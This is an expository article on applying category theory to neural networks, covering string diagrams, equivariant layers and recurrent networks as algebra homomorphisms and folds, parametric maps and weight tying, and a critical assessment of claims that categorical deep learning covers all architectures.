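# Categorical deep learning and category-theoretic interpretability of neural networks

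## Categories, string diagrams and what a reformulation can produce

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies processes and the ways they combine. It began in algebraic topology, and researchers have since used it in quantum physics, programming languages, probability and database design. It suits neural networks because a network is a chain of simple operations, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Since 2024, one group of researchers has applied category theory to neural networks in search of a general theory of how to design them, while a second group has used it to seek a definition of what it means to interpret a trained network.

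### Layers as morphisms

A small network might predict the price of a house from its floor area, its age and its distance from the nearest station. The first layer, f, turns these three numbers into two intermediate ones, and the second layer, g, turns those two into a price. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and one more number (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the total. For inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ it computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b).

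The function f maps ℝ³ to ℝ², and g maps ℝ² to ℝ, where ℝⁿ is the set of all lists of n real numbers. Running the network means applying f and then g, which is written g ∘ f.

A category abstracts this situation. It consists of a collection of objects, a collection of morphisms (arrows) between them, and a rule for composing any two morphisms that meet end to end. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition, which has two laws. Every object A has an identity morphism, id_A, which changes nothing when composed with another morphism. Composition is also associative, meaning that h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f. In the house example, the objects are ℝ³, ℝ² and ℝ, the morphisms include the layers, and the identity leaves a list of numbers unchanged. If the network had a third layer h, associativity means that grouping the first two layers would give the same result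 as grouping the last two. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) calls this category **NN**. Its objects are the spaces ℝⁿ and its morphisms are all functions between them, linear or not.

Layers can also run side by side. If k is the first layer of a second network with four inputs, then f ⊕ k takes seven numbers, gives the first three to f and the other four to k, and puts the two results next to each other. Categories with this sort of parallel composition are called monoidal. The two ways of composing obey an interchange law. If m is the second network's second layer, then (g ⊕ m) ∘ (f ⊕ k) = (g ∘ f) ⊕ (m ∘ k). Running both first layers and then both second layers gives the same answer as running each network from start to finish.

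A functor is a map from one category to another (or to itself) that preserves identities and composition, so that F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). Batching, the usual practice of feeding a network several inputs at once, is an example. For batches of two, the functor sends each space ℝⁿ to ℝⁿ ⊕ ℝⁿ and each layer f to f ⊕ f. It preserves composition because of the interchange law.

A natural transformation from a functor F to a functor G supplies one morphism α_X from F(X) to G(X) for every object X, such that α_Y ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ α_X for every morphism f from X to Y. This means that applying f before or after switching from F to G gives the same result. Copying is an example. Copying the details of a house and running a layer on both copies gives the same pair as running the layer once and copying its output, and this holds for every layer in **NN**. It would fail for a layer that makes random choices,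 because two separate runs could give different outputs, while two copies of a single output are always identical. Tull and colleagues use this property to tell deterministic processes from probabilistic ones.

### String diagrams, syntax and semantics

A string diagram is a drawing of a composite process in which wires stand for types of data and boxes for operations. In the diagram of the house network, read from bottom to top, a wire labelled ℝ³ enters a box f, a wire labelled ℝ² runs from f to a box g, and a wire labelled ℝ leaves g at the top. Parallel processes appear side by side, and an identity is a wire with no box.

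One can also open the boxes. Inside f, each of the three input wires splits in two at a dot, which stands for copying. One branch goes to the left neuron and the other to the right. Each neuron is a small diagram with three multiplications, an addition that includes the bias, and σ on top. The two output wires then enter the single neuron of g. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that the result is essentially the computational graph that engineers already draw.

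String diagrams add exact rules for redrawing. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) explains that the two sides of the associativity law are the same picture, as are the two sides of the interchange law, so neither equation needs to be stated. Diagrams also make some distinctions easier to see. In *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) give the example of p(q(x), q(x), y), where a computationally intensive operation q appears twice. The formula doesn't specify whether a computer should run q twice or run it once and copy the result. A diagram has to show one or the other, and the naturality of copying allows the first drawing to be replaced with the second.

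The drawing of the house network combines syntax and semantics. The syntax consists only of three named wires, two named boxes and the connections between them. The semantics assigns a space (ℝ³, ℝ² or ℝ) to each wire and a function (f or g) to each box. This assignment must respect composition, so it is a functor from a category of diagrams to **NN**.

Programming languages have the same division between the text of a program and what the program does. Piedeleu and Zanasi note that in a well-behaved language, the meaning of two instructions in sequence depends only on the meaning of each. Separating syntax from semantics also lets one diagram have several implementations. The boxes might be neural networks in one, probability tables in another and quantum circuits in a third. Tull and colleagues use the term "compositional model" for a string diagram together with such a functor.

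### Designing networks and reading them

A network's architecture is its form before training: its operations, how they are connected, and which weights it shares. Gavranović's talk *Categorical Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as the structure of the forward pass, the computation from input to output. The house network's architecture has eleven adjustable numbers, eight in the first layer and three in the second. Training sets their values, and the trained model is the architecture together with those values. Training the same architecture separately on house prices in Lisbon and in Oslo could produce two models with the same diagram but very different values.

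Designers often build knowledge about the data into an architecture through weight tying, which means using the same weights in several places. Symmetry is one systematic way to decide which weights to tie. Suppose an image has three pixels arranged in a ring, and let s be the operation that moves every pixel value one place round. A layer f is equivariant under s if f(s · x) = s · f(x) for every image x, so shifting the image before applying the layer gives the same result as shifting the output afterwards. A linear layer from three pixels to three pixels has nine weights. Equivariance forces the weight from pixel 1 to pixel 2 to equal the weight from 2 to 3 and the weight from 3 to 1, and it ties the other six in two groups of three. This leaves three independent weights and makes the layer a convolution, the basic operation of many image-recognition networks.

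Geometric deep learning turns this into a general method. The designer picks a group of transformations (such as translations, rotations or permutations), writes down the equivariance equation and solves for the layers that satisfy it. Gavranović and colleagues credit the approach with explaining convolutions through translations, and with explaining self-attention, the central operation of today's language models, through permutations.

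The equivariance equation is a special case of the law for natural transformations. A group can be regarded as a category with a single object and one morphism for each transformation. A functor out of that category picks out a space and specifies how each transformation acts on it. A natural transformation between two such functors is exactly an equivariant map. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025) builds its account of networks on this correspondence.

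Geometric deep learning describes transformations using groups, in which every transformation is reversible. Many steps in ordinary algorithms are not reversible. A route planner, for example, discards all but the shortest of several paths. The approach also tends to treat linear layers one at a time and offers little on the nonlinear functions between them. Gavranović and colleagues, who work at the start-up Symbolica, Google DeepMind and the universities of Edinburgh and Cambridge, set out to address these gaps. They argue that existing frameworks describe a network either by the constraints it should satisfy or by the sequence of operations that implements it, and that no theory properly connects the two. They propose to connect them with monads and their algebras, which generalise groups and their actions. This programme is called categorical deep learning.

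The second line of work begins after training and belongs with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the mechanisms inside it. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the term to Chris Olah and a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021, and an early definition compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three stages: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. In the house network, a researcher might pick one of the two intermediate numbers, propose that it measures how convenient the location is, and change it by hand to see whether the predicted price moves as expected.

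It is not obvious what the parts should be. For several years many researchers regarded single neurons as poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. Recent evidence makes neurons look more promising. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output, not only what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing as a working hypothesis that a network's own mechanisms are its readable building blocks. In categorical terms, this is a disagreement about which syntax suits a trained network, and experiments have to settle it. Gauderis and colleagues warn that if the syntax is badly chosen, even perfect descriptions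 of the parts will not explain the whole.

Tull and colleagues wrote their framework at the Oxford offices of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and their diagrams come from a tradition of reasoning about quantum processes. They treat an interpretation as an assignment of human concepts to the wires and boxes of a model, and they are clear that a drawing does not provide one. Someone can draw a transformer (the architecture built around self-attention) in full detail without knowing what any of its components means. They prefer models whose components have meanings from the outset. Gauderis and colleagues extend the framework to networks whose components did not start out with meanings.

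### Three questions about a reformulation

Putting a subject into new notation sometimes produces very useful results. The ZX-calculus, a diagrammatic language that generalises quantum circuits, is now the basis of state-of-the-art algorithms for simplifying those circuits. Piedeleu and Zanasi cite it as evidence that string diagrams can have industrial uses. But this does not guarantee similar results for neural networks, where nearly everything can be described categorically. Gauderis and colleagues concede that any model can be framed compositionally, and that doing so helps only when it serves a specific goal.

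Researchers in the field draw a similar line. Gavranović called the move from equivariant maps to their categorical counterparts "in many ways, a trivial step", but said it allows the right generalisation. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) describes categorical deep learning as typically descriptive and contrasts it with a method for deriving architectures from logical specifications. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) likewise presents its contribution as constructing architectures, not merely analysing them. Three questions help to establish which side of this line a piece of work falls on.

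One test of a categorical reformulation is whether it produced a new architecture that someone trained and compared with a reasonable baseline. Deriving the convolution again from more abstract principles does not pass, because engineers already had convolutions. Even when a new architecture passes, the category theory may not have led to the design and may only have been used to describe it afterwards.

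One test of a reformulation is whether it yields a claim about a trained network that an experiment could have refuted. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% is such a claim, although they needed no category theory to find it. A diagram of an architecture is not, because it would be the same for any weights.

*Did it yield a theorem or tool that other people can use?* Universal approximation theorems are a common example in this literature. They show that a given family of networks can approximate any function of a certain kind as closely as one likes, but not that training will find the right network. *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning* (2026) proves one for a generalised form of equivariance. Use by outsiders is a stronger sign of value. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) uses part of the categorical formalism to show that networks made of equivariant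 layers can realise all deep equivariant networks, and says the formalism made the theory more general.

Work that produces none of these things is redescription, which restates known designs or results in another language. That can still be worth doing. In the survey thesis *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, Crescenzi complains that bad notation and unclear explanations clutter machine learning research, and hopes that category theory can serve as a common language. A shared notation saves students from having to learn a new style of diagram with every paper. It can also make models quick to compare. For example, Tull and colleagues draw two simple kinds of model used to predict reoffending, the scoring system and the decision list. Both pass the inputs through a row of rules, and the diagrams differ only in the box at the top, which adds up the results in a scoring system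 and returns the first nonzero one in a decision list.

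## Equivariant layers and recurrent networks as algebra homomorphisms

Gavranović and colleagues distinguish top-down approaches, which specify a network by its constraints, from bottom-up approaches, which specify it by its operations. They argue that each approach has problems connecting to the other.

A designer who specifies a network by its constraints has to solve the equivariance equation before the network can run. Software libraries do this for permutations and three-dimensional rotations, but for other transformations the solution may not be known. Programming frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX can check that one layer's output has the right size for the next, but they can't easily establish that the whole program respects a symmetry. Gavranović and colleagues conclude that a theory joining constraints and programming has to generalise both group theory and functional programming,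 which builds programs by composing functions. The first half of their paper uses a single equation to describe equivariant layers and then recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

### Group actions as algebras

An endofunctor is a functor from a category to itself. A monad is an endofunctor M with two natural transformations, the unit η and the multiplication μ. For every object X, η has a component from X to M(X), and μ has a component from M(M(X)) to M(X). They must satisfy a unit law, μ ∘ ηM = μ ∘ Mη = id, and an associative law, μ ∘ μM = μ ∘ Mμ.

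A group G gives an example of these laws in the category **Set**, whose objects are sets and whose morphisms are functions. Here M turns a set X into G × X, the set of all pairs (g, x). Each pair can be read as an instruction to apply g to x that has not yet been carried out. The unit turns x into (e, x), where e is the group's identity, so the instruction is to do nothing. The multiplication merges a nested instruction (g, (h, x)), which is an element of M(M(X)), into (gh, x). The unit law means that adding a do-nothing instruction and then merging gives back the original. The associative law means that three nested instructions merge into the same result whichever two merge first. Both laws follow from the group's identity and associativity.

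An algebra for the monad M is an object A with a morphism α: M(A) → A such that α ∘ η = id and α ∘ μ = α ∘ M(α). For the group monad, an element of M(A) is a pair (g, x) in which g has not yet been applied to x, and α maps this pair to the transformed element g · x. The two laws become e · x = x and (gh) · x = g · (h · x), which define a group action.

An algebra homomorphism from (A, α) to (B, β) is a morphism f: A → B with f ∘ α = β ∘ M(f). This equation is usually drawn as a square, with M(A) and M(B) along the top and A and B along the bottom. Both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right must agree. Take a pair (g, x) in M(A):

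- Going down and then across, α produces g · x and f turns it into f(g · x).
- Going across and then down, M(f) produces (g, f(x)) and β turns it into g · f(x).

So f is a homomorphism exactly when f(g · x) = g · f(x) for every g and x, which is the equivariance equation.

The two algebras can hold different kinds of data. Gavranović and colleagues give the example of spherical convolutional networks, which process data on the surface of a sphere. The first layer takes one number for each point on the sphere and returns one number for each rotation in three-dimensional space. The rotation group acts on the two kinds of data by different formulas, but the same square defines the layer.

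### Two pixels

The smallest worked example in the paper is an image with two pixels, (x₁, x₂). The group has two elements, the identity e and the swap s, which exchanges the pixels. A linear layer has four weights:

f(x₁, x₂) = (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂)

Swapping the pixels and then applying the layer gives (ax₂ + bx₁, cx₂ + dx₁). Applying the layer and then swapping gives (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂). These must be equal for every image, so c = b and d = a. The layer's matrix therefore has rows (a, b) and (b, a), with two independent weights instead of four. The weight a multiplies a pixel's own value, and b multiplies its neighbour's.

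The layer is equivariant if and only if its matrix is symmetric and has equal diagonal entries. Crescenzi's summary of this result omits the second condition, saying that the layer is equivariant if and only if its matrix is symmetric. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) is a counterexample. It is symmetric, but it maps the image (1, 0) to (1, 2) and the swapped image (0, 1) to (2, 5), when equivariance would require (2, 1).

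A designer might instead want invariance, where swapping the pixels has no effect on the output. The group then acts trivially on the output, so that g · y = y for every g and y. The same calculation gives a = b and c = d. Each output is therefore a multiple of x₁ + x₂, so the layer discards everything else about the image.

This is all established geometric deep learning, and the paper presents it as such. The new wording gives a definition in which the group appears only inside M, so M can be replaced with something unrelated to groups.

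### From group actions to lists

The monad laws above do not use inverses. As Gavranović pointed out in the 2024 talk, G therefore only needs to be a monoid, which is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity. For example, repeatedly blurring a photograph is a monoid action, because blurs combine but nothing in the monoid undoes them. Maruyama's *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* instead generalises equivariance through natural transformations, replacing the group with a more general category. This category can be a monoid that describes updates over time, for example, or a partial order that describes a hierarchy.

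Gavranović and colleagues then drop the unit, the multiplication and all the laws. An algebra for an endofunctor F is an object X with any morphism r: F(X) → X. Homomorphisms must still make the same square commute.

The main example is the endofunctor F(X) = 1 + A × X, where 1 is a set with one element and + is disjoint union. So F(X) contains one special element and all the pairs (h, x) with h in A and x in X. A function from F(X) to X therefore consists of a value r₀ in X for the special element and a function r₁ that maps each pair (h, x) to an element of X.

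Lists of items from A form an algebra of this kind. The value r₀ is the empty list, Nil, and the function r₁ is Cons, which attaches an item to the front of a list. Every list can be built from Nil by applying Cons once per item. For example, [4, 0, 2] is Cons(4, Cons(0, Cons(2, Nil))).

Now let f be a homomorphism from lists to some other algebra (X, r₀, r₁). The square gives one equation for each part:

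f(Nil) = r₀

f(Cons(h, t)) = r₁(h, f(t))

The function returns r₀ for the empty list. For a list with first item h and remainder t, it processes t first and then uses r₁ to combine the result with h. Functional programmers call such a function a fold. For example, summing a list is a fold with r₀ = 0 and r₁(h, x) = h + x.

### A recurrent network as a fold

Suppose a gardener wants to estimate soil moisture from a record of daily rainfall, with the latest day first. The soil starts dry, so r₀ = 0. Each day it keeps half of the previous day's moisture, gains the day's rain and loses one unit to evaporation, and moisture can't fall below zero. This gives r₁(h, x) = max(0, h + 0.5x − 1). For rainfall of 2, then 0, then 4, the fold runs as follows:

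| Rainfall, latest day first | Calculation | Moisture |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | r₀ | 0 |
| [2] | max(0, 2 + 0 − 1) | 1 |
| [0, 2] | max(0, 0 + 0.5 − 1) | 0 |
| [4, 0, 2] | max(0, 4 + 0 − 1) | 3 |

This is a very small recurrent network. Its repeated unit, called the cell, is r₁, an ordinary neuron with weights 1 and 0.5, a bias of −1 and the nonlinear function max(0, z). Its inputs are new data and its own previous output, known as the hidden state. In a working network, the items might be words, the hidden state might be a list of several hundred numbers, and training would set the weights. The fold starts from the last item in the list, so a network that processes a sentence from left to right corresponds to a fold over the reversed sentence.

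Each cell determines exactly one fold. If two functions satisfy the equations for the same r₀ and r₁, they agree on the empty list, because both return r₀. If they agree on a list t, they also agree on Cons(h, t), because both return r₁ applied to h and the same value. By induction, they agree on every list. In categorical terms, lists are the initial algebra of 1 + A × X, meaning there is exactly one homomorphism from them to any other algebra.

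Hutton's *A tutorial on the universality and expressiveness of fold* emphasises that uniqueness can take the place of proofs by induction. For example, the gardener could build a second network that stores moisture on a scale ten times finer, with r₁(h, y) = max(0, 10h + 0.5y − 10). Multiplying by ten is a homomorphism from the first cell's algebra to the second's, so running the first network and multiplying its answer by ten is a homomorphism from lists to the second algebra. The second network is also such a homomorphism, and only one exists, so the two methods give the same answer on every rainfall record.

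Initiality also changes what training learns. In the two-pixel example, the designer fixes both algebras (the pixel swaps on the input and the output), and training selects one of the many homomorphisms between them by setting a and b. The learned weights are therefore in the horizontal arrow f of the square. For lists, fixing the target algebra determines the homomorphism, so training has to learn the algebra itself, meaning the cell, and the weights are in the vertical arrow r of the same square.

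### Why lists go beyond symmetry

Gavranović and colleagues describe the fold equations as generalised equivariance. Fold and equivariance equations both specify what must happen to the output when the input changes, such as when pixels are swapped or a new item arrives. Attaching an item is not a group action, because every transformation in a group action must have an inverse. Attaching a 4 to the front of a list has no inverse on the set of all lists, since some lists, including the empty one, don't begin with a 4. Gavranović and colleagues instead give the reason that attaching an item doesn't leave the list unchanged, but swapping two pixels usually changes an image too. The soil example also loses information, because the records [4, 0] and [4, 0, 2] both end with a moisture of 3 and no later step can recover the difference.

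For lists alone, however, a monoid would be nearly enough. The operations of attaching items form a monoid action, and only the starting value r₀ is extra. Trees are a bigger departure. A binary tree with data at its tips is either a single leaf with a label from A or a node that joins two smaller trees, and the matching endofunctor is F(X) = A + X². A fold over trees satisfies these two equations:

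f(Leaf(a)) = r₀(a)

f(Node(l, r)) = r₁(f(l), f(r))

r₁ takes two results at once, so it isn't a transformation of a single object, and no monoid action has this form. The corresponding architecture is the recursive neural network, which researchers have used on sentences that a parser has broken into phrases. For "not very good", the network first combines its representations of "very" and "good", then combines the result with "not". The paper's appendix mixes up two kinds of tree. It gives the cell an additional input from A at each node, which fits the functor 1 + A × X² for trees with labelled nodes, but not A + X².

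### Machines that keep running

A fold ends when its list runs out. For processes that can continue indefinitely, Gavranović and colleagues use coalgebras, which reverse the arrow of an algebra. A coalgebra for F is an object X with a morphism from X to F(X), which breaks a state down rather than building one up.

The simplest case is F(X) = O × X, where O is a set of outputs. A coalgebra turns each state into an output and a next state. Suppose the state is a number, the output is three times the state, and the next state is half of it. Starting from 8, the outputs are 24, 12, 6, 3 and so on. The function that sends a starting state to its infinite stream of outputs is called an unfold. It is unique because the coalgebra determines every output. In the linear case, Gavranović and colleagues show that the stream's infinitely many coefficients come from two numbers, here 3 and 0.5. If the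 coalgebra is learned, the unfold becomes a network that generates a sequence from a starting state.

Full recurrent networks, which both take inputs and produce outputs, correspond to a kind of automaton called a Mealy machine. In each state, a Mealy machine accepts an input and returns an output and a new state, so it is a coalgebra for the endofunctor that sends X to the set of functions from I to O × X, where I is the set of inputs and O is the set of outputs. The gardener could make a Mealy machine by adding a sprinkler that switches on whenever the updated moisture is below 1. With rainfall of 2, 0 and 4, the states are 1, 0 and 3, and the sprinkler runs only on the second day. The unfold sends each starting state to the machine's responses to every possible sequence of inputs from that state.

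Gavranović and colleagues remark that few people have described recurrent networks as learnable Mealy machines. They also define a cell based on the Moore machine, whose output depends on the current state but not the current input. In his thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), Gavranović asked whether these two machines would make suitable architectures. The later paper shows that both fit the definitions but reports no training runs, so it doesn't establish whether the Moore version has any practical advantage.

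### What the equations leave open

The fold equations fix the network's control flow by requiring it to apply the same cell once per item and to pass information between steps only through the hidden state. This rules out a network that uses unrelated functions for lists of three items and lists of four. The restriction matters in practice only because the hidden state is small. If the state could store the entire list, a fold followed by a final step could compute any function of lists, since the fold could save the list and the final step could compute the answer from it.

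The equations put no restriction on the cell itself. Even a cell that ignores its input and always returns zero is an algebra of 1 + A × X. So is a long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, although its state is a pair of vectors instead of one. An LSTM carries a separate memory through the sequence and uses learned gates to control what to keep. The blogger atry (2017), in *神经网络与函数式编程(三)怎么解释神经网络?*, made the equivalent point in programming terms, describing the LSTM and the related GRU as different step functions inside the same fold.

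The choice of step function strongly affects training. In the soil cell, the effect of one day's rain at least halves each following day, so less than a millionth of it remains after 20 days. Training signals shrink in the same way as they travel back through the steps, which makes it hard for a plain cell to learn from distant inputs. An LSTM can hold a gate close to 1 to retain useful information. At 0.99 per step, about 82% would remain after 20 steps. LSTMs broke records in machine translation and language modelling, according to the Wikipedia article *Recurrent neural network*. These cells are all algebras for the same functor, 1 + A × X, so a theory of which architectures train well would need more than the functor to distinguish between them.

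The link between networks and folds also predates the paper. Gavranović and colleagues credit Chris Olah, who set it out in his 2015 blog post *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*. Two years later, atry implemented Olah's correspondences in Scala, using the language's built-in fold to sketch a network for classifying whether a shopper's review was positive. Gavranović and colleagues added the connection to equivariance. Crescenzi considers the definitions of recurrent and recursive networks the paper's most significant new contribution. Even so, engineers already had all of the main architectures in this half of the paper, so as far as designs go, it mostly redescribes existing ones.

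The algebraic view has since led to an approximation theorem. In *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*, Mašulović rewrites group actions as coalgebras. A group action sends a pair (g, x) to g · x, while the corresponding coalgebra sends x to a table of g · x for every g in the group. For the image (3, 7), the table lists (3, 7) under e and (7, 3) under s. Equivariant maps are then exactly the coalgebra homomorphisms. Mašulović proves that, under certain conditions, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous equivariant map while remaining exactly equivariant.

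The proof takes an ordinary network that approximates the map and modifies it to have the required symmetry. For a finite group, it applies each transformation to the input, runs the network, undoes the transformation on the output, and averages the results. For example, this turns the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) into one with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3), which has the required form. Averaging over a group is a known technique, and the new part is a coalgebraic condition under which a similar modification works without a group. The theorem covers only maps between finite-dimensional spaces, so it doesn't extend to networks that take lists of any length as input.

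Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their account so far. Their calculations of which weights must be equal assume that every map is linear, but recurrent cells usually aren't. The fold equations also treat the cell as a fixed function and don't explicitly represent the parameters that training adjusts. To fill both gaps, they move to Para, a construction in which every morphism includes its parameters.

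## Parametric maps, weight tying and the claim to cover all architectures

Before training, a network is a family of functions, one for each setting of its weights. Gavranović and colleagues therefore move from ordinary functions to parametric functions in the second half of their paper. They use parametric functions to explain why recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step, and they propose the resulting algebra as a formal theory of neural network architectures.

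### Functions with parameters

Para has the same objects as the category it starts from, such as the spaces ℝⁿ. A morphism from A to B is a pair (P, f), where P is a space of parameters and f is a function from P × A to B. In the house-price network, the first layer has parameter space ℝ⁸, and its function takes eight parameters and three facts about a house and returns two intermediate numbers. The second layer has parameter space ℝ³.

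Composition puts the parameter spaces side by side. For (P, f) from A to B and (Q, g) from B to C, the composite has parameter space Q × P and the function

h(q, p, a) = g(q, f(p, a))

The house-price network as a whole therefore has parameter space ℝ¹¹, and each layer keeps its own parameters.

Para also has arrows between morphisms, which makes it a 2-category. These 2-morphisms are reparameterisations. A reparameterisation from (P, f) to (P′, f′) is a function r from P′ to P such that

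f′(p′, a) = f(r(p′), a)

The new network converts its parameters with r and then runs the old network. For example, a general linear layer on two pixels has four weights, and the function r(a, b) = (a, b, b, a) turns it into the swap-equivariant layer, which has two.

### Ten parameters instead of thirty

Suppose the gardener now records rainfall and temperature each day and tracks the moisture of two layers of soil. The recurrent cell c takes the two new measurements and the two previous moisture values, and it returns two updated moisture values. It needs two neurons with four weights and a bias each, so it has 10 parameters. Starting from a fixed state s₀, three days of measurements a₁, a₂ and a₃ give

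c(p₃, a₃, c(p₂, a₂, c(p₁, a₁, s₀)))

Composition in Para gives each use of the cell its own set of parameters, so this network has 30 parameters. Training it would produce three unrelated rules for how soil gains and loses water, and no rule for a fourth day.

The copy map Δ(p) = (p, p, p) solves the problem. It is a function from ℝ¹⁰ to ℝ³⁰, so it can serve as a reparameterisation, and applying it first gives

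c(p, a₃, c(p, a₂, c(p, a₁, s₀)))

This network has 10 parameters. For a year of daily records, the untied version would have 3,650 and the tied version would still have 10. In general, an untied network can't be converted into a tied one, because no function can turn three different sets of parameters into a single set that produces the same network.

Gavranović's thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, also uses the copy map to tie weights in other settings. Running the house-price network on a batch of two houses would take 22 parameters in Para, and the copy map reduces them to 11. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real ones. The diagram contains the discriminator twice, once for generated images and once for real ones, and the copy map gives both boxes the same weights. The thesis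 also derives that the gradients of tied weights add up in training, because the derivative of copying is addition. If the three days yield gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 for one weight of the soil cell, the shared weight has a gradient of 0.5.

*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) describes training as a whole, extending a framework from *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021). A lens is a pair of functions. The forward function maps A to B, and the backward function maps A × B′ to A′, taking the original input and a change to the output and returning a change to the input. Composing lenses runs their backward functions in reverse order, which reproduces backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients. A parametric lens also returns a change to the parameters. Layers, loss functions, learning rates and optimisers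 are all parametric lenses. The definition requires only a suitable abstract derivative, so it also covers Boolean circuits, the subject of *Reverse Derivative Ascent* (2021). In these circuits, the parameters are bits, addition is exclusive-or, and the derivative indicates which bits to flip. Take the circuit "p AND a" with p = 0, a = 1 and a correct output of 1. The circuit outputs 0, the derivative with respect to p is 1, and the update flips p to 1, which corrects the output. If a were 0, p could not affect the output, so the update would leave p unchanged.

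### Why copying appears

Engineers tied weights long before anyone defined Para, and in most software they do it by calling the same layer twice. Gavranović and colleagues aim to give formal criteria for when tying is correct. They start from the square that defines a fold and add parameters to every side except the one that attaches an item to the list.

One route around the square attaches the latest day to the record and then runs the whole recurrent network on it. Attaching a day takes no parameters, so this route uses one set, p. The other route runs the network on the older days with parameters p and then applies the cell to the latest day with parameters q. For the soil cell, the first route has 10 parameters and the second has 20, so they can't be the same morphism. A 2-category allows a weaker relationship, in which a 2-morphism connects the two routes and the square is called lax.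 Here the 2-morphism is the copy map, which sets q equal to p.

The same thing happens to the laws for a monad algebra. Suppose that on dry days the soil keeps a fraction p of its moisture, so that after n days a moisture of x has become α(p, n, x) = pⁿx. Numbers of days form a monoid under addition, and the laws for its actions become

α(p, 0, x) = x

α(p, m + n, x) = α(p, m, α(p, n, x))

In the first law, the left side has a parameter and the right side does not need one, so the parameter must be deleted. In the second, the right side uses α twice and needs two parameters, so p must be copied. With p = 0.5, eight units of moisture fall to one after three days, whether the gardener computes all three days at once or one day and then two more. If the gardener used 0.8 for the last two days, the result would be 2.56 and the law would fail.

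A lax algebra is a parametric map like α together with the two 2-morphisms that connect the sides of these laws. Gavranović and colleagues prove that the 2-morphisms make the parameter space a comonoid, which is an object with a rule for copying and a rule for deleting. Copying and then deleting either copy must give back the original, and copying either copy again must give the same three copies. A rule that sent p to (p, 2p) would fail, since deleting the first copy leaves 2p. Among ordinary sets and functions, the only copying rule that satisfies both conditions sends p to (p, p).

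The theorem therefore derives weight tying from the laws of an algebra, but the designer still has to decide which parts of a network should form an algebra. Multilayer recurrent networks usually share weights across time but not between layers, and the theorem does not explain this difference. It also assumes a rule, called a strength, for moving parameters inside the monad. For trees, the strength already copies the parameters to both branches, so the lax square accounts only for sharing between successive levels.

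The step from the theorem to the networks it is meant to explain is also not fully proved. In ordinary category theory, an algebra for an endofunctor such as 1 + A × X corresponds to exactly one algebra for a related monad, which the paper obtains by applying the endofunctor repeatedly. The same correspondence in Para would connect a single recurrent cell to the fully unrolled network, but Gavranović and colleagues state it only as a conjecture. They check directly that the copy map works for the recurrent cell, and they unroll the other cells in the same way. The main text nevertheless describes recurrent and recursive networks as lax algebras for free parametric monads without mentioning the conjecture.

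### What "all architectures" covers

The paper's full title is *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*. According to a footnote, "theory of all architectures" should be read as a unit, and "algebraic theory" isn't meant in its technical sense. The abstract uses the more modest phrase "many architectures".

In one sense the stronger claim is trivially true. Every network is a function with parameters, and therefore a morphism in Para. Every network is also an algebra homomorphism for the identity monad, which leaves each object unchanged and puts no constraint on the maps between objects. So it matters more how much of a design follows from the choice of algebra, which varies considerably.

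| Architecture | What the 2024 paper provides |
|---|---|
| Convolution on two pixels | Solves the equivariance equation and finds the tied weights |
| Graph networks, spherical networks and networks equivariant under a general group | Specifies the group, the data and the actions, and refers to earlier papers for the layers |
| Recurrent and recursive networks, Mealy and Moore machines | Derives the control flow and weight sharing, but leaves the cell open |
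| Self-attention | Cites geometric deep learning's account of it as permutation equivariance |

The last row is the most important in practice, because today's language models rely on self-attention. For each word in a text, a self-attention layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every key and returns an average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well. Reordering the words reorders the outputs in the same way, so the layer is equivariant under permutations.

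Many other layers are also permutation equivariant, such as one that adds the average of all the inputs to each input. Permutation equivariance therefore allows attention but doesn't explain why a designer should choose it. The usual method of solving for linear layers can't produce attention, which isn't linear because it multiplies parts of the input by one another. Working language models also add information about word order and usually prevent words from attending to later ones, both of which break the symmetry.

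The thesis *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* comes closer to describing a transformer. It points out that the attention operation has no parameters of its own, and that the learning takes place in the preceding layer, which produces the queries, keys and values. Para can therefore represent attention as a morphism without parameters, composed with an ordinary parametric layer. This correctly describes how the parts connect, but doesn't derive that structure from anything simpler. Lists, by comparison, have a universal property, since they are the initial algebra of their endofunctor. The thesis asks whether any version of the transformer has such a property, and concedes that "very little is known" about this. It also omits the details of residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, and of normalisation, which keeps numbers at similar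 scales.

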